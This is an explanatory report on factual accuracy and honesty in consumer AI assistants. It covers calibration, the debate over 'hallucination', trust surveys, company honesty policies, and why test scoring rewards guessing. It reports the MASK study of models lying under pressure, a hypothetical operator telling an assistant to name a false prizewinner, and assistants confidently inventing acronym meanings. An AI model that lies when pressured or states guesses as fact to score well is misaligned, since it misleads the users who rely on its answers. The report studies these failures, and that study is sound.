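# Factual accuracy in consumer AI assistants: what is expected, how it fails and what follows

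## What makes an assistant's answer accurate, truthful or honest?

An AI assistant is a consumer product that answers questions in conversation. The best known are ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and Copilot, and the AI summaries that search engines show above their results serve much the same purpose. Hundreds of millions of people use these products to look up facts. Some of the answers are false, and a false answer often reads exactly like a true one. An answer is accurate if it matches the facts, but whether it is honest depends on the system that produced it and is harder to judge.

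### How an answer is made

Every assistant uses a language model, a network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time from probabilities it has learned. *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes* (Pantsar and Fabry, 2024) describes the two stages in which developers build the model for ChatGPT. In pre-training, they run a very large body of text through the network until it can rank which token most probably follows a given sequence. They don't enter facts one at a time. *Large language models and their big bullshit potential* (Fisher, 2024) gives the example that "Paris" follows "the capital of France is" far more often than "Berlin" does in the training text, so the probable continuation is also the true one. This works well when many texts agree, but the network still produces a continuation when the texts are few or conflict.

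In the second stage, fine-tuning, people judge the model's replies, and the developers use those judgements to train it to give replies that users will find helpful. Factual correctness is one aim of this stage, along with fluent language and avoiding harmful content.

When a user types a question, the model calculates probabilities for the next token, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. It sometimes picks a less probable token, because a little randomness makes the prose more varied. The same question can therefore get different answers. Earlier turns of the conversation also affect each new reply.

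Many assistants add retrieval, in which the software fetches web pages or documents and gives them to the model to answer from. This changes the model's source material but not how it generates an answer. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) recounts how, in February 2025, Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, cited a real web page and repeated its April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact.

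### Accuracy, honesty, calibration and abstention

An answer is accurate if it matches the facts. Truthfulness applies the same standard to everything a system asserts. *Representation Engineering* (2023) defines a truthful model as one that avoids asserting false statements. An honest model asserts what it thinks is true. This distinction between truthfulness and honesty goes back to *Truthful AI* (2021). A model can fail to be truthful because its beliefs are wrong or because its statements differ from its beliefs. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls the first failure incompetence and the second dishonesty.

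All this depends on the word "belief", which is awkward to apply to software. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's belief as the answer it gives when it isn't under pressure to say otherwise, provided its answers to related questions are consistent. A lie is then a statement that differs from that belief and is meant to make someone accept it as true.

The test asks a model about each fact in two ways. One prompt gives the model a reason to state something false, for example by requesting a press statement that the truth would undermine. Other prompts ask about the same fact neutrally three times, with two extra indirect questions for yes-or-no facts. A second model identifies what each reply claims. The test measures honesty by comparing the pressured statement with the belief inferred from the other replies, and accuracy by comparing that belief with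 the truth.

The paper tested 30 models on about 1,500 examples, and none of the models it charts was plainly honest under pressure more than 46% of the time. In a set of 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). The models date from early 2025 and better ones have replaced them, so the scores are out of date. The prompts were also designed to provoke lies, so the scores don't show how often models lie in answer to ordinary questions. But the results do show that making a model more knowledgeable doesn't necessarily make it more honest.

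When a model's neutral answers disagree with one another, Ren and colleagues record "no belief", and by their definition the model cannot be lying. But a reply that presents one of those answers as settled fact still misleads the reader about its certainty, so for a consumer, honesty has to include showing how sure the assistant is. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models, has separate entries for "Do not lie", "Express uncertainty" and avoiding factual errors, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*.

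Calibration is the match between an assistant's stated confidence and the share of its answers that are right. *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* illustrates it with weather forecasting. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it should rain on 30% of those days. Calibration is a property of many answers taken together, not of a single reply. It also differs from accuracy. An assistant that is right nine times in ten but always sounds certain is badly calibrated, yet it is far more useful than a perfectly calibrated one that is right three times in ten and states 30% confidence each time.

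Abstention means declining to answer, or replying "I don't know", instead of guessing. It protects honesty but makes the assistant less useful. *Truthful AI* points out that a system that makes no statements trivially satisfies every definition of truthfulness and honesty, so developers also have to aim for informative answers.

### One question, five replies

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of asking who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature. The correct answer is Jon Fosse, and the paper's example of a false answer is Haruki Murakami. Suppose an assistant has no web access and must answer this question from its training alone.

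| Reply | What lies behind it | Accurate? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Jon Fosse." | The model gives this name however the user words the question. | Yes | Yes |
| "Jon Fosse." | Several names were about equally probable, and the random pick fell on Fosse. | Yes, by luck | No, because it presents a guess as fact |
| "I'm not sure who won that year." | Several names were about equally probable. | Nothing to check | Yes |
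| "Haruki Murakami." | The model gives this name however the user words the question. | No | Yes |
| "Haruki Murakami." | The model gives Fosse when the question is neutral, but a bookseller running the assistant has told it to promote Murakami. | No | No |

From a single reply, a reader cannot tell a well-founded correct answer from a lucky guess, or an honest mistake from a lie. Checking the name against the Nobel records shows only whether the answer is accurate.

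Repeating the question would help with the other column. An assistant that had made a lucky guess would give different names, one that was sincerely mistaken would repeat its error, and one that had lied would answer "Fosse" once the bookseller's instruction was removed. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) sorts errors in roughly this way, by putting each question to a model in many equivalent wordings. It finds that the labels stabilise after about ten wordings, but hardly anyone looking up a prizewinner will ask that many times.

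A test that counts only correct answers gives credit for a lucky guess and none for "I'm not sure", which affects how models behave. A true statement can also be a lie. If a model consistently answered Murakami but an instruction pushed it to name Fosse, Ren and colleagues' formula would mark the reply as a lie, even though it gave the reader the right name.

### The dispute over "hallucination"

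A false answer is usually called a "hallucination", but researchers disagree on what the term covers. According to Liu and colleagues, it came into language model research from machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. Summarisation researchers then used it for anything the source document did not support, even if it was true. As models began answering questions from memory, it came to mean fluent text that is factually wrong.

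An answer can be a hallucination in the old sense but not the new one, or the reverse. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that reads a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and, when asked where Holmes lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. The reply is true but contradicts the passage. The microscopic bees example is the opposite case, since it is faithful to its source but false. Liu and colleagues propose that anyone using the word "hallucination" should first state what counts as the truth and which source takes precedence when sources conflict. The practical definition for consumer products is a broad one that covers any plausible statement a model produces that is false or unsupported by its source.

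Kim and colleagues would reserve "hallucination" for errors that a model states with confidence, because readers at least know to check an answer that expresses doubt. When they audited papers with the word in the title at five leading conferences, only 35% defined it that way. Of the 24 first authors who answered their survey, 23 thought that researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four reported having done so in their own work. An error rate in a headline may therefore include answers in which the assistant expressed doubt.

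Other critics object to the metaphor itself. A hallucination is a perception of something that is not there, but a language model has no senses, as Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) note in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*. They prefer "confabulation", the psychiatric term for false details that some patients produce without intending to deceive or recognising that the details are false. The term implies that the speaker is filling a gap in memory from pattern and context.

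"Confabulation" has since picked up two technical meanings that nearly contradict each other. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* uses it only for answers that are wrong and arbitrary. In its example, a model given the same instructions each time sometimes names the right molecular target for the drug sotorasib and sometimes a wrong one. Kim and colleagues use it only for errors that persist however the question is reworded or the settings are changed, as when an assistant names Murakami every time. They would call the sotorasib errors "semantic illusion", because the model was able to give the right answer, and the same goes for an assistant that wavers between Murakami and Fosse. In their tests, correction methods worked far better on these wavering errors than on persistent ones, which probably need new information or retraining.

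In 2024, the philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater called ChatGPT's output "bullshit" in Harry Frankfurt's sense. Unlike a liar, who opposes the truth, Frankfurt's bullshitter pays no attention to it. Their minimal version, "soft" bullshit, requires only indifference to truth, not an intention to mislead anyone about what the speaker is doing. Their Scientific American article *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* contrasts ChatGPT with Macbeth, whose normally reliable eyesight fails when he sees a dagger that is not there. On their account, ChatGPT produces falsehoods by the same process that produces its true sentences, so a falsehood does not mean that something has gone wrong. They therefore attribute its falsehoods, and the blame for them, to its design.

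Fisher accepts much of this but doubts that a thing without a mind can be indifferent, or can be a speaker at all. Fisher instead defines machine bullshitting by the process, as issuing a factual claim in reply to a factual question without first assessing whether it is true. Bullshitting in this sense is curable. In October 2023, ChatGPT gave Fisher a detailed story about the former British prime minister John Major falling into a pond. In November, it replied to the same prompt that no record of such an incident existed. Fisher took this as a sign that some check on truth had been added in between. Two conversations cannot establish that, particularly when replies vary at random. But if a developer can add a working check, indifference to truth describes particular products and not language models as such.

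Pantsar and Fabry would drop all three metaphors. They regard factual mistakes as the expected result of a system built to be right most of the time, and they worry that words for describing human minds mislead users about the software they rely on. They seem right about the risk, but "hallucination" is now too common to replace, and it does little harm as long as nobody takes it for an explanation.

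### Where people meet these answers, and who is answerable

The party that chose the model, wrote its instructions and presented its answer to a reader is responsible for that answer in the everyday sense, whatever a court might decide about damages. This holds whether the answer is judged for accuracy, truthfulness or honesty.

With chat apps this is simple. OpenAI runs ChatGPT, Google runs Gemini and Anthropic runs Claude, each on its own models. Microsoft's Copilot relies heavily on models from other companies, but Microsoft decides how those models appear and what they may search. People who use a chat app have at least chosen to consult an AI.

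That is less true of search summaries, which appear whether or not the person searching wanted one. The search company is responsible for the summary. The publishers of the pages beneath it wrote the source text but have no say in how the model condenses or combines it. People can easily fail to notice that they are reading AI output. Shao cites a survey in which 99% of Americans had used a product with AI features and only 64% realised it.

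Notification summaries make authorship even less clear. Apple's software can condense several phone alerts into a line or two, and the summary may appear beside the name of the news organisation that sent them. Readers will naturally attribute the summary to that organisation, although Apple's model generated it and only Apple can correct it.

On the social network X, users can tag Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and get an answer in the thread. xAI is responsible for what Grok posts there. The user who tags Grok words the question, sometimes with a false premise, and everyone else in the thread reads the answer without having asked for it.

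Customer service bots have the longest chain of companies behind them. A shop, bank or airline puts the bot on its own site, usually with a model from one supplier and perhaps software from another, and the customer deals only with the business. The business also has the correct answer in its own files, since most questions are about its prices and rules. When Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer about bereavement fares, a case Shao also cites, the customer brought a claim against the airline.

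## Why do people and companies expect the answers to be true?

Most people who look up facts with an assistant say they trust the answers, but the figures are much lower in surveys of the whole public. Both can be right, because pollsters asked different people different questions.

### What people say about trust

*Generative AI and news report 2025*, from the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford, uses a survey by the polling company YouGov of about 2,000 people in each of six countries (Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US) in June and July 2025. Of those surveyed, 54% had seen an AI-generated answer to one of their searches in the past week, and half of that group trusted such answers "strongly" or "somewhat". When YouGov asked everyone about particular products, only 29% trusted ChatGPT, 18% trusted Gemini and 12% trusted Copilot.

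*AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that 75% of those who used AI to answer factual questions trusted the answers, compared with 76% for advice and 72% for news. Simon co-wrote the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), which added Australia, Finland and Norway to the six countries surveyed earlier. In those six countries, 18% of people had asked AI a factual question in the past week, up from 11% in 2025 and 6% in 2024.

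The Reuters Institute's yearly survey of news habits, the Digital News Report, found lower trust in chatbots. Its chapter *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 20% of people worldwide trust news from chatbots, while 37% trust most news most of the time. In the UK, only 6% trust chatbot answers, according to the trade magazine Press Gazette.

| Survey | Who answered | What they were asked about | Share who trust it |
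|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI report, 2025 | Everyone, six countries | ChatGPT | 29% |
| Generative AI report, 2025 | People who had seen AI search answers | Those answers | 50% |
| Digital News Report, 2026 | Everyone, worldwide | News from chatbots | 20% |
| Digital News Report, 2026 | Chatbot users | News from chatbots | 44% |
| Digital News Report, 2026 | Non-users | News from chatbots | 17% |
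| Generative AI report, 2026 | People who used AI for factual questions, nine countries | The answers | 75% |

Much of the spread comes from who answered. Only 10% of people surveyed for the Digital News Report used a chatbot for news in a given week. If 44% of them trust it and 17% of everyone else does, the average is just under 20%, so the headline figure is mostly the opinion of people who don't use chatbots for news. Individual products score low for a similar reason, since fewer than 30% of people in France, Japan and Argentina had heard of Copilot in 2025.

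More people get news from chatbots in countries where trust in chatbots for news is higher. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports an R² of 0.81, so differences in trust statistically account for about four-fifths of the differences in use between countries. The Reuters Institute suggests that getting news from a chatbot is still a deliberate choice, so people who distrust chatbots don't start. But people may also come to trust a chatbot by using it, and a single survey can't show how much each explanation contributes.

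The wording of the survey questions probably matters too. In the nine-country survey, 72% of those who used AI for news trusted it, compared with 44% in the Digital News Report. My best guess is that people judge answers they have received themselves more kindly than "news from chatbots" in general. The choice of countries doesn't explain the gap, since the Digital News Report includes India, Kenya and Nigeria, where trust is comparatively high, and the nine-country survey includes none of them.

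People can trust an assistant without expecting every answer to be true. When the 2026 survey asked people why they use AI, 64% chose faster and easier answers and 56% chose the ability to converse, according to Simon. Only 21% said they got more reliable information from it than from other sources. Respondents in 2025 gave similar reasons in their own words. One trusted AI search answers because they were fast and "usually close to what I'm looking for". The Reuters Institute calls this satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for accepting something good enough instead of searching for the best. Many respondents also said they checked answers about health or politics elsewhere.

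Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, goes further, using a UK study by the polling company Ipsos for the AOP, a trade body for online publishers. Users didn't say the answers were "good enough"; Reeves infers this from how few people would open the sources behind an answer. Of the rest, some stopped because the answer satisfied them, but others stayed to ask the chatbot a follow-up question. The inference fits the comments from 2025, but it doesn't give a percentage of users who knowingly accept unreliable answers, and publishers who are losing traffic have an interest in the conclusion.

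Knowing more about AI seems to lower trust slightly. The 2026 survey tested AI literacy with 52 true-or-false statements. According to notes on the report by the research site fg-zettelkasten (2026), people with higher scores had heard of more AI products. Among people equally aware of AI products, those with higher scores trusted AI slightly less, mainly because they knew more about its limitations.

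### Where the expectation comes from

People are used to typing a question into a search engine and getting something usable back. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched people carry that habit over to an assistant. They recruited 20 participants at one British university, with an average age of 25, who had used other conversational AI but not Copilot. Each participant thought aloud while using the Copilot sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser to research the health effects of a cooking ingredient and to plan a day out.

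Most participants pictured Copilot as running a web search and summarising the results. This is roughly how it works, and Copilot reinforces the idea by displaying its search terms while the user waits. Participants assumed that it chose popular pages, though they disagreed about what "popular" meant. They often felt that its results ought to be accurate and come from authoritative sources, but when the researchers pressed them, some doubted that software could tell which sites were reputable. When Copilot failed to find what they wanted, they frequently blamed their own wording, which gave them no reason to think less of the assistant.

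Links to sources raised trust further. Participants took a citation as a sign that the answer was sound, usually without opening it. One participant, who had asked about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme, opened a link and found a site about a training course with "thyme" in its name that teaches people how to talk to someone in distress. The participant still thought the answer was correct because it sounded logical, but began to have doubts. The study had twenty participants at one university, so it can't show how common this reasoning is, but it does show how a citation can reassure someone without supporting the answer.

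People also trust an answer more when they trust the source it cites. Reeves (2026), in *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands*, reports that in the Ipsos study of 1,000 people in the UK, more than 90% trusted an answer that cited a source they trusted completely. The figure was about 25% for a source they neither trusted nor distrusted and about 10% for one they distrusted completely. People can therefore trust an answer because it cites a newspaper they trust, even when the answer gets the newspaper's story wrong.

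Fluent prose also leads people to expect true answers. A person who writes a clear, detailed paragraph about a drug or a tax rule usually knows something about it, so readers have learned to treat good prose as a sign of knowledge. A language model can produce the same prose without the knowledge. Seymour and colleagues cite earlier research in which people expected human-like interfaces to be better at tasks that call for human intelligence.

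Experience also leads people to expect true answers. Suppose an assistant gets 95% of a person's questions right and its errors fall at random. Someone who checks ten answers has a 60% chance of finding no mistakes (0.95 multiplied by itself ten times). Most people don't check ten answers, and an unnoticed error feels just like a correct answer. People may also trust an assistant's answer about medication because its answers about cookery were good. Seymour and colleagues describe experiments in which people treated AI agents as having one general intelligence, even after seeing evidence against it. But people who see a model fail early on tend to underestimate it afterwards.

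Advertising also encourages people to expect true answers. Google introduced AI Overviews to the American public in May 2024 with the slogan "Let Google do the searching for you". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, compared using GPT-5 to talking to a PhD-level expert when the company launched it in August 2025. Claims like these encourage people to let AI find and judge information for them.

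### What the companies promise

OpenAI publishes its intentions for its models in the Model Spec. The October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025), gives wrong medication dosages as an example of harm from a model's mistakes, and lists avoiding factual errors and expressing uncertainty among the ways to reduce such harm. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes truthfulness as a default that only an explicit instruction can override, such as a user's request for a different factual stance. OpenAI also commits never to use its own hidden instructions in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity.

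The rule on showing doubt has been weaker, even though a warning that an answer may be wrong is often what readers need most. In Mowshowitz's list of the rules in an earlier 2025 version, "Do not lie" and the rule against factual errors need an explicit instruction to override. "Express uncertainty" is only a guideline, which OpenAI says a model may relax based on cues from the context.

OpenAI usually writes the rules in its Model Spec for behaviour it hopes its models will reach within about three months, and it doesn't claim that they already meet them. Training can lag behind a new rule or accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, and it can never cover every situation users create.

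Anthropic sets out its aims for Claude in a document it calls a constitution. Claude should basically never lie to anyone it deals with, and that includes white lies. Dishonesty isn't formally one of the constitution's absolute prohibitions, but Anthropic wants Claude to treat it almost as if it were. Claude should also convey no more and no less confidence than it has, even when that means disagreeing with official scientific or government bodies. A business that builds a product on Claude may give it another name or limit its topics, but may not have it deceive users with false information that could harm them. The bookseller who told an assistant to name Murakami as the Nobel winner would break this rule.

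Anthropic wants Claude to be honest partly because Claude talks to so many people that a lie which looks kind in one conversation could damage trust in all the others. It also argues that as AI systems become more capable than people, people will need to be able to rely on what the systems tell them.

These promises mainly concern honesty, but users want accuracy. An assistant that sincerely names Murakami keeps the promises and still misinforms everyone who asks. OpenAI's rules go further because they cover factual errors as well as lies.

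xAI's best-known promise is broader and vaguer. In April 2023, Elon Musk said he wanted to build a "maximum truth-seeking AI", and xAI has since described Grok in similar terms. As a slogan this is more ambitious than anything in the Model Spec, but it doesn't settle what Grok should do when it is unsure. Google has taken a more defensive line on its search summaries. In a legal dispute, The Decoder reports, it argued that people can check the sources behind a false AI-generated claim, just as they can with ordinary search results.

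### The small print

The same companies warn users against relying on the answers. OpenAI has long displayed a line beneath ChatGPT's message box saying that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that users should check important information. In its December 2024 terms of use, OpenAI also tells users not to treat the output as a sole source of truth or as a substitute for professional advice. Anthropic shows a similar notice with Claude, Google warns that its AI search answers may include mistakes, and xAI has warned in its terms that Grok's output may contain hallucinations.

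A company can aim for truthful answers while admitting that some will be false. But the same notice appears under every reply, whether the reply names Paris as the capital of France or guesses at a drug dose, so readers can't use it to decide which replies to check. Checking every reply would remove most of the time saved, and saving time is the main reason people give for using assistants. A warning attached only to doubtful answers would be far more useful, and the rules on expressing uncertainty are supposed to produce this. Seymour and colleagues suggest markers of low confidence for the same reason, along with a button that opens the user's question in a search engine.

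A general notice, read as a statement of what a product is for, is hard to reconcile with an advertisement that compares the product to an expert. Whether such a notice changes anyone's behaviour or protects a company in court is a separate question.

### What standard should an assistant meet?

In its argument, Google treats an assistant much like a search engine, where the company helps people find information and they judge it for themselves. Participants in Seymour and colleagues' study pictured Copilot in the same way, and this view requires little of developers, so they can release useful products early. But a search engine mostly shows pages that others wrote, while an assistant writes new statements and can combine two accurate pages into a false sentence that neither publisher wrote. An assistant answering from training alone may also offer no source to open. Many of the Copilot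 participants said they would check an answer with the same search engines they thought had produced it.

An encyclopedia seems a closer comparison because people consult it for the answer itself, but it has editors and leaves most things out. It can contain errors too, but once the editors correct an article, every later reader gets the corrected version. An assistant composes each reply afresh, so nobody can review its answers in advance, and correcting one reply may leave the error in the next. An assistant held to an encyclopedia's standard would also often have to decline to answer, which would disappoint the 35% of people using chatbots for news who told the Reuters Institute that they like being able to get an answer to any question.

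The case for a professional standard is strongest where a mistake can injure someone. According to Simon, one person in five in the six original countries had used AI for advice in the past week, and most people who use it this way trust it. A good doctor or lawyer asks about the client's circumstances and refers them elsewhere when a question goes beyond their competence, and an assistant could do both. But professionals also have licences, insurance and a client they can examine or interview at length. A company facing the same duties might have its assistant refuse all medical and legal questions, which would hurt people who can't afford a professional. Anthropic tells Claude never to regard an unhelpful reply as automatically safe. Under the OpenAI rules that Mowshowitz lists, the assistant should provide information without giving regulated advice. That distinction is hard to maintain,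 because people may act on information such as a drug dose as if it were advice.

In *Truthful AI* (2021), Owain Evans and colleagues proposed that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are false statements that a system could feasibly have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false when it made them. Evaluators can apply this standard without proving an intention to deceive or settling whether software has beliefs. The standard can also become stricter as the technology improves, because more errors become feasible to avoid.

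If an assistant in the Nobel Prize example states "Haruki Murakami" as fact but gives other names when asked again, the falsehood looks negligent, because its developer could have detected the inconsistency by repeating the question. A consistent error might be excusable if the assistant had no web access, but not if it could have quickly looked up the winner. A lucky guess of "Jon Fosse" would not violate the standard, because the statement is true. Evaluators would therefore have to test a system over many questions, as they do for calibration, to catch one that habitually guesses.

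Somebody also has to decide what is false. Evans and colleagues propose institutions that would test AI systems before and after release, but warn that political interests could capture them for censorship or propaganda. Anthropic wants Claude to follow the evidence even when it contradicts official positions, so an evaluator that relied on those positions would penalise Claude for disagreeing, even when Claude was right. This risk is small for questions about prizewinners or train times, but much larger for disputed questions in politics or medicine.

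For consumer assistants, negligent falsehood still seems the best of these standards. It allows for some mistakes, but an avoidable error still counts against the assistant even if the user could have checked the answer. It can also include part of the professional standard, since a chance of error that is acceptable in a film recommendation may be unacceptable in a dosage. But the standard lacks numbers, so someone would have to decide how likely a claim must be to be wrong before stating it as fact counts as negligent, and how much searching or checking a developer should pay for before its assistant replies.

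## Why does a language model state falsehoods with confidence?

In May 2025, researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, a computer scientist on their team, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Their paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), traces such answers to pre-training, which makes some false guesses almost unavoidable, and to the tests that developers use afterwards, which reward guessing. Research on models' internal workings and on their tendency to agree with users has identified two more causes.

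### Why prediction produces errors

Pre-training teaches a network which text probably comes next, but nobody labels the sentences true or false. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language account of the research, compares this to sorting photographs of pets. An algorithm can learn to tell cats from dogs because each has a recognisable look, but it can't learn to tell a pet's birthday because nothing in the picture depends on the date. Similarly, large models rarely get spelling or matching brackets wrong because these follow patterns, but they can't work out a stranger's birthday that way.

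Kalai and colleagues turn this intuition into a theorem by linking the writing of statements to an easier task, which is judging whether a given statement is valid. Take a large set of plausible statements, some valid and some false. Half the items on the test come from the training text, which the theorem assumes to be free of errors, and the other half are false statements picked at random. Any language model can take this test. It marks a statement as valid if it gives that statement a probability above a cut-off, which is 1 divided by the number of false statements. The theorem then says:

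error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − (number of valid statements ÷ number of false ones) − miscalibration

The term in brackets is tiny when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. Miscalibration here is the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cut-off and the share of the training text those statements make up.

The factor of 2 comes from the two ways of misjudging a statement. If the model accepts a false statement, it gave that statement a probability above the cut-off, so it would write the statement at least twice as often as it comes up in the test. If the model rejects valid statements, part of the training text lies below the cut-off, and a calibrated model has to put about the same total probability there. Valid statements are few, and each one below the cut-off has only a tiny probability, so most of what the model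 writes from that region must be false.

Suppose one person's birthday never appears in the training text and the model has to name a date. It has no basis for preferring any date, so it gives each of the 365 a probability of 1/365. That is below the cut-off of 1/364, so the model rejects every date, including the true one. It judges all the false items correctly and all the valid ones wrongly, an error rate of 50%. The minimum error rate in writing is twice that minus 1/364, or 99.7%. A model picking a date at random would be wrong 364 times in 365, which is also 99.7%.

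The argument depends on the model being calibrated, which pre-training tends to achieve. If a model systematically gave too much probability to the statements above the cut-off, scaling those probabilities down by the same factor would improve its predictions, and training would tend to make that correction. The evidence from GPT-4 fits this. Its probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely after pre-training, and less closely after the later stages of training.

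A well-calibrated model can sound certain about a guess because calibration is a property of the probabilities inside the network, and the user sees only the words. A model that gives 1 September a probability of 1/365 can still pick it and write "was born on 1 September", because people write about birthdays that way. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) points out that a model is unlikely to continue such a sentence with "actually never mind, I have no idea" when its training text contains no retractions of that kind. The model learns its confident tone from the training text, just as it learns grammar. Adding many honest "I don't know" statements to that text would not be enough to remove the errors, since the newer theorem already allows for such statements.

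### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala started this line of work with a 2023 paper that estimates how often a model can be expected to make things up. Their example is a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday because the reviews were good. It is useful for a phone keyboard to suggest "sandwich" after "tuna", but a model that writes whole sentences of this kind will make up details about what people ate, and no rule would let it work out which sentences are true.

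An old statistical method, due to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, can estimate how many such facts are missing from the training text. A birdwatcher who has logged 1,000 sightings, including 50 species seen exactly once, can estimate that the next bird has about a 5% chance of being a species not yet on the list. Similarly, if many facts appear only once in a sample of text, many others must be missing from it.

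Kalai and Vempala proved that a calibrated model's rate of hallucination on arbitrary facts is at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in training. Their analysis included neither questions nor the option to abstain. Kalai and colleagues added both in 2025 and gave an example: if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong immediately after pre-training. With a billion training examples and 364 wrong dates per person, corrections in the exact bound lower that minimum to about 19%, before any allowance for miscalibration. The same theorem shows that some calibrated model can keep its error rate close to the share of facts seen once, so nobody can prove a much higher minimum in this setting.

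The errors in the theorem come from facts the model never saw, not from those it saw once, which it may well have memorised. The once-seen facts give an estimate of how many others the model never saw. Kalai and colleagues report that later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely support the predicted relationship between hallucination, once-seen facts and calibration.

The theorem also predicts where models should do well. Country capitals and Einstein's birthday appear many times in training text, and models rarely get them wrong. The theorem gives no reason to expect errors in arithmetic either, because arithmetic follows rules. References to books and articles fit the theorem less well. Most titles should appear many times, since authors list their work on web pages and CVs and several indexes copy the details, yet invented references have been among the best-known errors.

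Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of their research, suggest that this error occurs because a network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Some other errors have a similar cause. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The model receives the word as a few chunks, such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one.

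Real training text also contains falsehoods, which a model can learn as readily as facts. A prompt can also assume something false. Kalai and Vempala give the example "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named", which has no true completion, but a model trained to continue text will tend to produce some names. Web search supplies many missing facts but also brings in errors from the pages it finds.

A less obvious limit of the 2023 theorem is its definition of a fact. *Innovation* (2026) points out that Kalai and Vempala count a statement as a fact if it belongs to the source the training text came from. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate if it wrote a true sentence that Wikipedia doesn't contain. This matches the older use of "hallucination", but it means that the theorem is about going beyond the source, and is about truth only if the source is both accurate and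 complete.

### Why guessing wins on tests

Unlike the pre-trained models discussed so far, the assistants people use have had further training to make them more helpful and truthful, but they still guess. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three popular assistants what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude described an investment fund and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". None asked for context or said it didn't know.

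According to the two papers, language models state falsehoods with confidence because developers judge them with tests, most of which give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. A guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" has none. However unsure the model is, some answer has a higher expected score than abstaining.

A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number between 0 and 1 that the examiner chooses. If the model's best answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is

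p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero when p(1 − t) exceeds (1 − p)t. The pt terms cancel, leaving p > t. So answering raises the model's expected score only when its chance of being right exceeds t. An examiner who wants answers only above 50% confidence should deduct 1 point for an error. For 75% the deduction is 3 points (the 2025 preprint misprints it as 2), and for 90% it is 9.

Suppose a model takes a test of 100 questions. Its best answer has a 95% chance of being right on 60 of them and a 30% chance on the other 40. If it answers everything, it should get 57 of the first group and 12 of the second right, for a total of 69 right and 31 wrong. If it abstains on the 40 doubtful questions, it should get 57 right and 3 wrong.

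| Points lost for a wrong answer | Confidence needed (t) | Score if it answers all 100 | Score if it abstains on 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 69 | 57 |
| 1 | 50% | 38 | 54 |
| 3 | 75% | −24 | 48 |
| 9 | 90% | −210 | 30 |

With no penalty, guessing scores 12 points higher, so a leaderboard would rank the guessing model higher even though it makes ten times as many errors. The order reverses once the deduction for a wrong answer exceeds about 0.43 points, the value for t = 30%. So even a modest penalty would be enough to stop this model from guessing.

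Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten influential tests they examined give no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, grades replies to real users' messages from 1 to 10. Its rubric may still favour guessing, because it gives 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply that contains hallucinations.

A comparison of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, shows the effect of this grading. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. On accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks higher, even though it was wrong about three-quarters of the time. When the researchers told both models that only correct answers would earn credit and that they should guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini scored 21.8% and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini had scored lower before because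 it abstained.

The same paper then tested whether a developer who cares about scores would adopt a method that reduces errors. In this method, the model answers a question twice and abstains if its answers disagree. The researchers tried it on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all of which newer models have since overtaken. It reduced errors in every case, but a developer judging by accuracy would have rejected it because it also reduced accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Gemini and from 49% to 36% for Grok.

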